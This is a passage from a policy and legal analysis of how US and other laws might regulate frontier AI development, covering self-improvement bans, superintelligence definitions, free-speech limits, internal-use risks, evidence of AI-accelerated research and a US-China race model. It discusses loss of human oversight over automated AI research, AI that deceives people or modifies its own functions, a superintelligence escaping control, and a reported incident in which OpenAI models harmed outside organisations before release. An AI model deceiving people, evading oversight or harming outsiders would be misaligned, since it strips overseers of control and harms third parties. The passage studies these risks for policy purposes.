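Only the first two kinds can restrict development in advance, and neither covers Finch. Bommasani and colleagues are wary of general measures of company size, such as headcount, because a small company can build a very capable model. Ball and Ramakrishnan see the exemption for small companies as a benefit, since it protects start-ups and lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on the biggest developers. The exemption makes sense while frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but it would not if many companies could do what Finch did.

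Covering Kestrel's developer unnecessarily does little harm if the law requires only a safety plan and some reports, because these cost almost nothing compared with $3 billion. Requiring a licence or a pause would be much harder to justify.

A legislature could cover Finch by adding a test of abilities as a second trigger. But companies would then have a reason not to test, since a bad result would bring them under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan find this especially worrying because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about their models. Requiring tests would remove that incentive, but the law would then need another threshold to decide who must test.

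### When automated research becomes self-improvement

In November 2026, Representative Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and said that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority in the new Congress. The quotations appear in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in the libertarian magazine Reason. Representative Khanna has planned a similar measure, which Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

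The restricted development is hard to define because AI already helps to build AI. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, the software that prepares data and runs training. He also asks whether it would matter if the agent ran experiments and chose the best results. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, distinguishes a bounded improvement from one that improves the process of finding further improvements.

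A court that looked only at effects could treat almost any gain in efficiency as self-improvement. Suppose Heron redesigns the software that proposes and scores experiments. Every later experiment benefits, so this looks like the start of a self-improvement loop. Fixing a fault that leaves a tenth of the company's chips idle looks like a bounded improvement, but it also lets researchers run more experiments and find the next improvement sooner.

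A law that defined the development it restricts by runaway progress would be enforced too late. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI that automates AI research would make progress keep accelerating. Better AI speeds up research, but each new improvement may be harder to find than the last. Nobody can tell from a single experiment which effect will be stronger, so prosecutors would have to wait until the acceleration they wanted to prevent was under way.

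A law could also forbid an AI system to design and train its successor without human involvement. Heron's developer could comply by having an engineer click "approve" before each run. If the law instead covered every contribution by AI, it would apply to most of the engineering at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the new code.

A statute could regulate specific events instead of using the general term. It might require a named employee to review the plan before an AI system starts a training run above a certain size or changes the tests its successor must pass. Company logs would show whether the review took place. This rule would keep a person involved in these decisions without necessarily slowing the research much, so it better suits people who fear a loss of oversight than those who want to stop the research.

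Lorica thinks it is practical, at least in principle, to require companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop the next one, but he asks who would set the standard. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use first. Customers' use may never show what the model would do with access to a laboratory's research tools.

Regulators could also measure the speed of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Reason, METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A government could use such an estimate to decide when to begin pacing development. The estimate would be weak evidence against an individual engineer, because it reflects the work of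 a whole company.

### Superintelligence and its "precursors"

The Sanders–Casar definition of superintelligence changed within weeks. The early-September summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders included systems that only match human performance, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the bill the sponsors introduced on 23 September, a system had to exceed human cognitive ability, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Stan adds that it had to do so in most domains or tasks.

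The newer wording excludes a system that only equals people, but a court would still need to know which people a system must surpass. A frontier model may already qualify if it is compared with a typical adult at law, chemistry and translation, but it may not if it is compared with the best specialist in each field. "Most" is also hard to apply without an agreed list of domains. Legislators could name particular tests and a comparison group, but developers could then train a model to score just below the limit.

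A system would also count as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so judges would have to rely on predictions from experts, who disagree.

The bill defines the "precursor characteristics" that it also bans as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason reports that it lists six and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. Some are much broader than others:

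- **Automating AI research.** The first characteristic is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors' own press release described today's models as able to automate research to build smarter AI, so the bill would apparently ban Heron. The word "possess" would extend the ban to anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model with the same ability.
- **Hacking.** Security companies use this ability to find weaknesses in their clients' computers, with permission.
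- **Deceiving people.** Read literally, this could include a model that bluffs at poker or writes fake scam emails for staff training.
- **Modifying its own functions.** An AI agent that rewrites its standing instructions after a mistake might qualify, although its weights stay the same.
- **Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.** Developers already test for this ability, which makes it the easiest to apply. The law would still need a baseline, such as what a chemistry graduate could do with textbooks and a search engine.

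The sponsors can answer that they mean to cover today's most capable models and have the dangerous abilities removed under federal supervision. But a developer probably couldn't remove Heron's ability to speed up AI research without making it worse at programming in general. The bill's system of charters for advanced AI would then be of little use to frontier companies, since their best models would remain illegal after the pause ended.

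The criminal penalties make the breadth more serious. According to Reason, they extend to reckless violations, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that an engineer meant to break the law. Due process requires a criminal statute to give fair warning. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a crime involved "a serious potential risk" of injury. The Court objected mainly that judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime instead of looking at what the defendant did. A jury could examine Heron's actual abilities, but under the phrase "could lead to" it would also have to imagine what Heron's successors might become.

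### Where a research exemption ends

Laws that regulate release usually don't restrict research, so they have to define when research ends. Under the custody test in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, as the text appears on congress.wiki, lending Heron to a university that wanted to test it for dangerous abilities would count as deployment by its developer.

SB 53's exception for development and evaluation avoids this result but could be abused in a different way. The company could offer Heron to 100,000 paying customers as a "research preview" and collect their comments. A court could disregard the label and ask whether people were relying on the model for ordinary work, but a limit on the number of testers would be easier to enforce.

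A ban on research needs an exemption for work that should stay legal, most obviously safety research. But the same study can improve both safety and capability. For example, developers use people's ratings of answers to train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This method makes models safer, but it also helped turn them into useful commercial products. If the exemption depended on purpose, a company could describe much of its ordinary research as safety work.

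An exemption based on size is easier to check. Officials could allow any experiment that uses less than a certain amount of computing, though Finch could still make its discovery within that limit. Officials could also approve projects one at a time, but they would have to predict what an experiment was likely to find. NIH faced the same problem during its pause on virus research.

### Code, weights and the First Amendment

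In the United States, a law that clearly defines AI development can still be unconstitutional if it restricts speech. When a law targets speech because of its content, the government must usually show that no less restrictive law would serve a compelling interest, and it seldom succeeds. Courts apply an easier test to laws aimed at conduct, based on *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a Supreme Court case about burning draft cards. Such a law can stand if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than that interest requires.

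The main decisions on computer code come from 1990s disputes over encryption. The government required a licence to publish some encryption software online, because foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the rule. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the decision is not binding precedent.

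In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may have more freedom to regulate code because code also performs functions. The Second Circuit applied that reasoning in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted what the program did.

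None of these cases involved model weights. A training program produced Heron's weights, a long list of numbers that nobody can read as an argument or an explanation. They are more like the part of a program that does something than the part that communicates. A developer could reply that researchers study weights and learn from them. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Their view fits the cases reasonably well, but it is still a prediction.

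A limit on training compute looks like a rule about conduct, since it restricts how a company uses its machines. Developers have two respectable arguments that it also restricts speech. The Supreme Court described creating information as speech in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), and training arguably creates information. The Court also struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), and a company might compare chips with ink. The government would answer that it was limiting a dangerous machine, regardless of any opinions in the machine's output. It would probably have the better case if the limit applied to all large training runs, whatever their subject.

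Much depends on whether a model's answers are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. A trial court's preliminary ruling does not settle the question nationally.

Bans on publishing research are the most vulnerable to legal challenge. PauseAI's proposal to forbid the publication of new training architectures would stop scientists from explaining ideas to one another, and American courts are especially hostile to orders that prevent publication in advance. The government did obtain such an order in *United States v. The Progressive* in 1979, against a magazine article about hydrogen bomb design. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the order. A ban on running certain experiments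 would be easier to defend, because scientists could still publish theories and criticise the ban.

Requiring a licence to publish weights falls between those two kinds of restriction. If courts decided that weights were speech, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, would probably require the licensing authority to decide quickly and give the developer prompt access to a judge. Restricting the sale of online access to Heron raises fewer difficulties, since the government can argue that it is regulating a commercial product.

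Disclosure rules restrict companies much less than a ban does, but they raise a separate problem by compelling speech. Courts usually let the government require businesses to state uncontroversial facts about their products. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably gone too far by making social-media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Under that decision, a state can more safely require Heron's developer to report its training compute or a theft of the weights than to publish its opinion of how likely Heron is to cause a catastrophe.

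## Does serious harm arise before a model is released?

A law that first applies when a model is released comes early enough only if the model harms nobody while its developer holds every copy. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that in July 2026, OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, caused a security incident that affected outside organisations. AI safety experts argued that the models might have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development. Fist and Khan add that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less complex incidents.

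A test to decide whether to release the model to customers would not have protected those organisations, because the harm came from inside the company. Tests can even add to this danger, since testers have to let a model try things it might do badly or maliciously. A law that requires more testing therefore also needs rules on how the company contains the model during the tests. The incident is strong evidence for rules on security and internal use, but weaker evidence for limiting research, because better containment might have prevented the harm while the research went on.

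### What regulators can see inside a company

Kwon and Casper examined how far the law reaches before a model is released, comparing the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the federal Hawley–Blumenthal bill as they stood in January 2026. They found gaps on all three points they checked: whether each covered internal use, whether its assessments kept up with a model that keeps changing, and how a regulator would find out what the model could do.

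The gap in coverage comes from wording such as California's undefined "extensively" and the federal bill's narrow definition of deployment. The gap in assessment arises because developers can change an internal model every day. Suppose Heron's developer assesses it in January, then spends February training it on the company's code and connecting it to new tools. By March Heron may be much more capable, but California's law lets the company decide which changes are big enough to disclose, and it may have judged each one minor. The state's next quarterly summary need not include the test data. The EU's code requires a new assessment when a model's abilities change materially, for example through access to more tools, but the company decides what counts as material there too. Different teams can also adapt copies of an assessed model for their own work, turning one model into several.

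Regulators' lack of information is harder to fix. Under the federal bill, officials could demand Heron's code and weights, but only if they knew Heron existed. From New York's register, officials can learn which companies to ask, but not which models those companies have. For a model that never reaches the market, European regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures, because the detailed report on a model is due only when that model goes on the market. California protects certain employees who report dangers, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's act. They contrast these arrangements with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

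Kwon and Casper studied legal texts, so their findings show what a company could keep from regulators, not that any company has hidden a dangerous model. One outside review suggests what regulators might learn with better access. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read a private version of its August risk report along with much other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

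SB 53 leaves that judgement to the developer. METR, an informed outsider, reached a somewhat different judgement, which is a good argument for giving independent assessors access to models before release. METR had this access only because Anthropic agreed to it, and Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information from what METR published.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The case for pacing research depends on whether AI is speeding up AI progress. Evidence from 2026 is mixed, partly because researchers measured different things.

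*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt them. A model's "time horizon" is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

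METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR treats the average time of the people who finished a task as the task's exact length, although some tasks had few successful attempts or none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the results to allow for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were consistently wrong by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

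Research also includes tasks that a computer cannot grade, such as choosing which experiment to run. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from inside the companies are lower still. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It did not expect overall progress to speed up as much as its counts of code and experiments. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) summarises the success rates OpenAI published in November. AI agents finished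 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

An agent that succeeds about half the time still needs someone to check everything it does, so Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, Naam calculates that the best models should have reached 26.7 hours at the start of September. OpenAI's internal estimate of the real figure was roughly 12 minutes and Google's was roughly 9, so the extrapolated figure is 133 and 177 times as long. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks, while real work is messy. The comparison is rough, because it converts a general score into hours and some of the tasks that employees gave their agents may have been impossible. It also leaves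 out Anthropic, which had published less detailed data.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before, a change that none of the figures above measures. From August to October, METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. The METR staff tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

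Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate depends heavily on the method. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't settle the matter by checking the data because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors.

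By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found no significant acceleration in Google DeepMind's own work, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) adds that Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The new model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

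A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). He used the term loosely, to mean any AI that helps build its successors.

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale and covers released models from all the main developers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, though possibly only on work with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics. Fist and Khan noted that the index showed no further acceleration as of August 2026. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and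 ahead of the earlier trend (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, November 2026), but one high score is not enough to establish a new trend.

These results can all be accurate. METR examined one company and some of its unreleased models, whereas Epoch AI's index records progress only after a company releases something. If Anthropic had sped up and its rivals had not, an index of the whole industry would show a smaller change.

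AI can also do a lot of research without speeding up progress. Suppose Heron lets its developer run twice as many experiments each month, but the next improvement takes twice as many experiments to find as the last one did. The company's models would then improve at the same rate as before. Its managers could correctly report both that progress had not accelerated and that AI was a major factor in it, because without Heron progress would have slowed to half the rate.

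By late 2026, AI was clearly doing much of the work in AI research, but the best evidence that this had made models improve faster came from a single company, which withheld most of the data. This is a reason to require companies to report such data to the government, but it gives legislators little help in deciding what rate of improvement is too fast.

### When the release decision is the safeguard

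A developer can prevent some harm by controlling access to a model. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, let selected organisations use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers had anything similar. Fist and Khan mention the US government's 30-day early-access programme as another way to give defenders a head start.

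Ordinary safeguards would have been a poor substitute for restricting access. Someone repairing a program and someone attacking it both begin by looking for the flaw, so a filter that blocked the search would have stopped both. Anthropic could instead choose who had access, but only because it had not published the weights. A rule on release suits this kind of danger, and there is a case for giving the government a say, since another company might have put Mythos on sale immediately.

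A head start is useful only if defenders can act on it before attackers get a comparable model from another company or an open-weight release. In computer security they often can, because a software company can send a fix to millions of machines. Fist and Khan doubt that a head start would work against biological attacks. If a model made it easier to create a dangerous virus, nobody could protect the whole population that quickly.

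Withholding Mythos Preview from the public also did not reduce risks inside Anthropic. The company still had the model and tested how well it could speed up AI training. A regulator worried about automated research could not have relied on the restricted release to address that risk.

### Cheap models and new tools after release

Much of the observable harm comes after release, from people using available models. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or bought access to commercial models from illicit resellers. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new methods, and that good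 security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

A limit on frontier research would have done little to prevent these attacks, because they did not need a frontier model. A test for unprecedented abilities might not have kept the cheap models off the market either, because the methods were familiar. Prosecution and better security address the problem more directly. Companies that sell online access can, however, act against illicit resale by checking customers' identities and closing suspicious accounts, and a law could require them to do so.

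Attackers can also get more out of a released model than its developer did in testing. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources of these "non-model gains", which are improvements that do not come from advances in the underlying model. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, and the rest work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

One source of added capability is extra computing when someone uses the model. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model with about a hundredth as many parameters as Kestrel, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used a technique that generates many answers and repeatedly combines them. This weakens rules that apply only to the most powerful models, because an attacker may be able to match a restricted model by running an unrestricted one for longer.

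Another source is the software around the model. Suppose testers ask Heron to read a program and it finds no serious flaw. After release, someone connects it to a code search tool and a debugger, so it can run the program, see where it fails and try again. Heron may now find the flaw, even though its weights have not changed. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, built this way, was the first AI agent based on a language model to discover a previously unknown security vulnerability. Outsiders have since built similar systems, and anyone can copy the design once it is public.

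The third source is data or equipment that the tester does not have. A government could turn Heron from a mediocre hacking model into a dangerous one by giving it classified information about unpatched software. Few people hold such assets, so governments are far more likely than ordinary criminals to benefit in this way.

Many developers test models with tools attached, but they can't try every arrangement that millions of users might invent. Goemans and colleagues suggest a more practical standard, in which testers estimate what an attacker with a given budget could get the model to do in a given time. They also recommend monitoring models after release and setting rules for companies that build systems on models or rent out the computers that run them. Some of those rules would move responsibility away from developers such as Google DeepMind, which has an obvious interest in that result.

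The evidence is still persuasive, but testing models before release has some use. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules on models remain necessary and note that elaborate tools can add more to a strong model than to a weak one. Keeping a very capable model out of an attacker's hands therefore also limits what the attacker can gain from better tools.

### Risks that no single stage covers

The table sets out how far rules at each stage could deal with the main dangers.

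| Danger | Rules on research and internal use | Rules on release | Rules on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model harms outsiders during a company's own tests or work | Can require containment, monitoring and prompt reports | Apply too late | Reach the company only if its own use counts |
| Research moves too fast for people to check | Can require disclosure, human review or a slower pace | Delay public access while research continues | Apply too late |
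| A new model gives many attackers a skill that few had before | Can protect the weights from theft | Can give defenders access first | Punish attackers after the harm |
| Criminals use cheap open models for familiar attacks | Have little effect, as the models already exist | Cannot recall published weights | Can punish attackers and require better security |
| New tools make a released model more dangerous | Cannot foresee most of the tools | Can require realistic tests and repeated checks | Can cover those who build or run the tools |

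Biological weapons need attention at every stage. Fist and Khan report that existing models can design working virus genomes and do much better than human virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work. A rule that applied only at release would not prevent theft or misuse inside the company, and a weaker model that passed a release test might become more useful to an attacker once someone connected it to better tools or data. Punishment after an attack would come too late to prevent the harm. Fist and Khan therefore also want investment in defences that do not depend on controlling any model, such as protective equipment, although these take time to develop and distribute.

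Models that keep learning after release would make development and deployment harder to separate. Heron might pass every test in March and learn dangerous behaviour from its users by June. Goemans and colleagues explain that most current language models do not learn this way, because training on new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones. If researchers solve that problem, a regulator would have to treat each widely used model as still in development and check it repeatedly.

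Some harm may not be caused by any single model or user. Suppose hundreds of financial firms use agents built on Heron, and all the agents share a small flaw that makes them sell when prices fall sharply. Each agent might pass its tests and each firm might obey trading rules, yet together the agents could turn a modest fall into a crash. Goemans and colleagues call such results "diffusion effects", because they come from how widely people use AI and how the systems interact. To prevent them, a financial regulator would need to know how many firms depend on the same model, which no single firm could tell it.

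## Would restrictions hand the lead to China?

American law can stop Heron's developer from training a more powerful model, but it can't stop a laboratory in Hangzhou. Opponents of restrictions on development therefore argue that the United States would slow itself down while China carried on.

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China "by a lot", Roll Call reported. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) also quotes his promise not to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, had called at the same meeting for "the responsible pacing of AI".

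The objection also comes from people who take the dangers seriously. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks Anthropic was right to warn about self-improving AI and favours attempting international control. But he writes that "China is unlikely to play ball" and that its interest in safeguards is largely a way to blunt America's advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published the article but takes no position of its own.

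The objection combines three claims:

- China would not stop if the United States did.
- China would then catch up and take the lead.
- A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of racing.

If any of these is false, the objection fails. The last depends partly on values. Suppose a pause would make a Chinese lead 30 percentage points more likely, and someone thinks such a lead would be a fifth as bad as a global catastrophe. The pause's expected harm is then 0.3 × 0.2, or 6% of the harm of a catastrophe, so it is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a catastrophe by more than six percentage points. A pause that only the United States observed might not achieve that, because a Chinese company could cause the catastrophe instead.

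### Why each side races

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another, can show why two countries might race even if both would prefer to slow down. In the table, each country chooses whether to restrict development. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

| | China restricts | China races |
|---|---|---|
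| United States restricts | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China restricts, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by restricting. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by restricting. The United States does better by racing in either case, and so does China. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had restricted. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to restrict doesn't solve it, because each country gains by breaking its promise.

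Now suppose that a country racing alone might build a model that nobody can control, and would suffer the catastrophe too. This danger cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5. If the United States is sure that China will restrict, it now prefers 3 to 2.5 and restricts as well. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, but so is a mutual race, because a country that expects its rival to race still prefers 2 to 1.

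The outcome then depends on trust. If the United States thinks China will restrict with probability *p*, its expected payoffs are:

- 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from restricting;
- 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p* from racing.

Restricting is better when *p* is above two-thirds. If the danger of a mutual race lowered the payoff from both racing to 1.5, restricting would be better when *p* is above one half.

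Trump and his critics in effect disagree about which of these games the two countries are playing. Trump described a contest with a prize for the winner. Scher says nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its enemies, but a superintelligence that escaped control would destroy the country that built it. Each government will act on the numbers it believes, so if American officials fear a catastrophe and Chinese officials don't, China will still race.

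A country also makes this choice more than once. If the two countries in the original game chose again every month, one that broke an agreement would gain 1 in the first month but lose 1 in every later month, because the other country would then race too. Patient governments could therefore keep such an agreement. Recursive self-improvement weakens this reasoning, since a few months of secret progress might give a country a lead that its rival could never close.

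The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* argues that companies have less to gain from racing than they think. Businesses are years from making full use of existing models, so a slowdown would give AI companies' revenue time to catch up with their spending. That might make an agreement more attractive to companies, but a government that wants AI for its armed forces doesn't have to wait for businesses to adopt it.

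### How much safety a lead can buy

A country that is ahead can give up part of its lead to improve safety and still finish first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team in the model has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and that team's safety level is the probability that the AI causes no disaster.

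A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Without one, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount *d*. The leader chooses safety level *s*. The follower can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it accepts defeat, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as:

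*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, the leader can sustain a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, that level doubles to 0.6. If theft then halves the lead, the safety level drops back to 0.3.

In the model, a larger American lead leaves more room for caution, as opponents of restrictions argue, but so does less hostility, as supporters of talks argue. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams make the race more dangerous. Better information about everyone's capabilities does too, because teams take bigger risks when they know how close a rival is. This is a reason for inspectors to keep the capabilities of a country's AI models private when they check that it is obeying a limit. The teams in the model cannot sign an agreement, so the results describe what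 happens if diplomacy fails.

People usually measure the lead in months. *America and China*, an article by Dan Wang for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, puts American companies six to nine months ahead. If China kept its present pace, a three-month pause in American training would use up a third to a half of that lead. A pause of several years would use up all of it, which is why most advocates of a long pause want a treaty. A required test before release would use up much less, because Heron's developer can keep working on the next model while it waits.

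Theft can end a lead immediately. If a foreign government copies Heron's weights, it has an equally good model without having trained one, and the developer may lose the time it set aside for safety work. Belfield (2024) noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the best state hackers.

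A rival can also copy a more capable model without breaking in, by training its own model on the other's answers. This is called distillation, and the rival can collect the answers through an ordinary customer account. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

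Copying helps China catch up but doesn't by itself let it overtake the United States. If American companies stopped at Heron, Chinese companies could copy Heron but would then have to find the next improvement themselves. An American pause would therefore slow any Chinese company that depended on copying. But it would also give thieves more time to steal the best existing model, so the United States would lose more than it gained from a pause without strong security.

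### The gap in chips and data centres

Goldstein expects the American lead to be short-lived because it depends mainly on access to computing power, which China is determined to match. Evidence from Epoch AI suggests that matching it will take years. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares the two countries' leading designers of AI chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Both express computing power in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022.

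| Measure | United States | China | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing capacity | About seven times China's | – | Freedom Frequency |
| AI chips made by the leading designer in 2026 | Nvidia: roughly 6 million | Huawei: 1.5 million | Somala and Bye |
| Computing power of those chips | About 25 times Huawei's | – | Somala and Bye |
| A leading data centre | Colossus 2 in Tennessee: about 1.1 million H100-equivalents | Horinger: about 81,000 | Cottier and Bye |

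Huawei's Horinger data centre in China has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, far below Colossus 2's current capacity.

Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Its manufacturing partner, SMIC, can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, because American export controls block the sale of the necessary machines. Huawei plans to compensate by making bigger chips, linking 8,192 of them into one system and eventually stacking layers of circuits. The stacked design won't reach Huawei's AI chips until 2030, and Nvidia may have something similar two years earlier.

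China has plenty of electricity, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that the new power supplies China is building could narrow the gap. Extra power helps a company run inefficient chips, but Huawei also has too few chips.

The shortage does not prevent China from training powerful models. If each H100-equivalent averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second, Horinger could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about five weeks. Colossus 2 would need two and a half days. Huawei's chips would probably take longer than five weeks, since Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented. Even so, a Chinese company with one big site could train a model that American law treats as potentially dangerous, though it would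 have far less computing left for experiments and customers.

Chinese developers are learning to manage with domestic chips. In December 2026 the laboratory DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Running a model for customers is easier than training one because it requires less communication between chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training as well. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

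There is good evidence that China could reach today's American frontier within a year if American companies stopped advancing, but much weaker evidence that it could then advance as fast as they do now. The United States would also keep its chips during a pause, so if the pause failed, its companies could restart with several times as much computing power as their rivals, although they would have lost months of research.

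### Export controls and the ways around them

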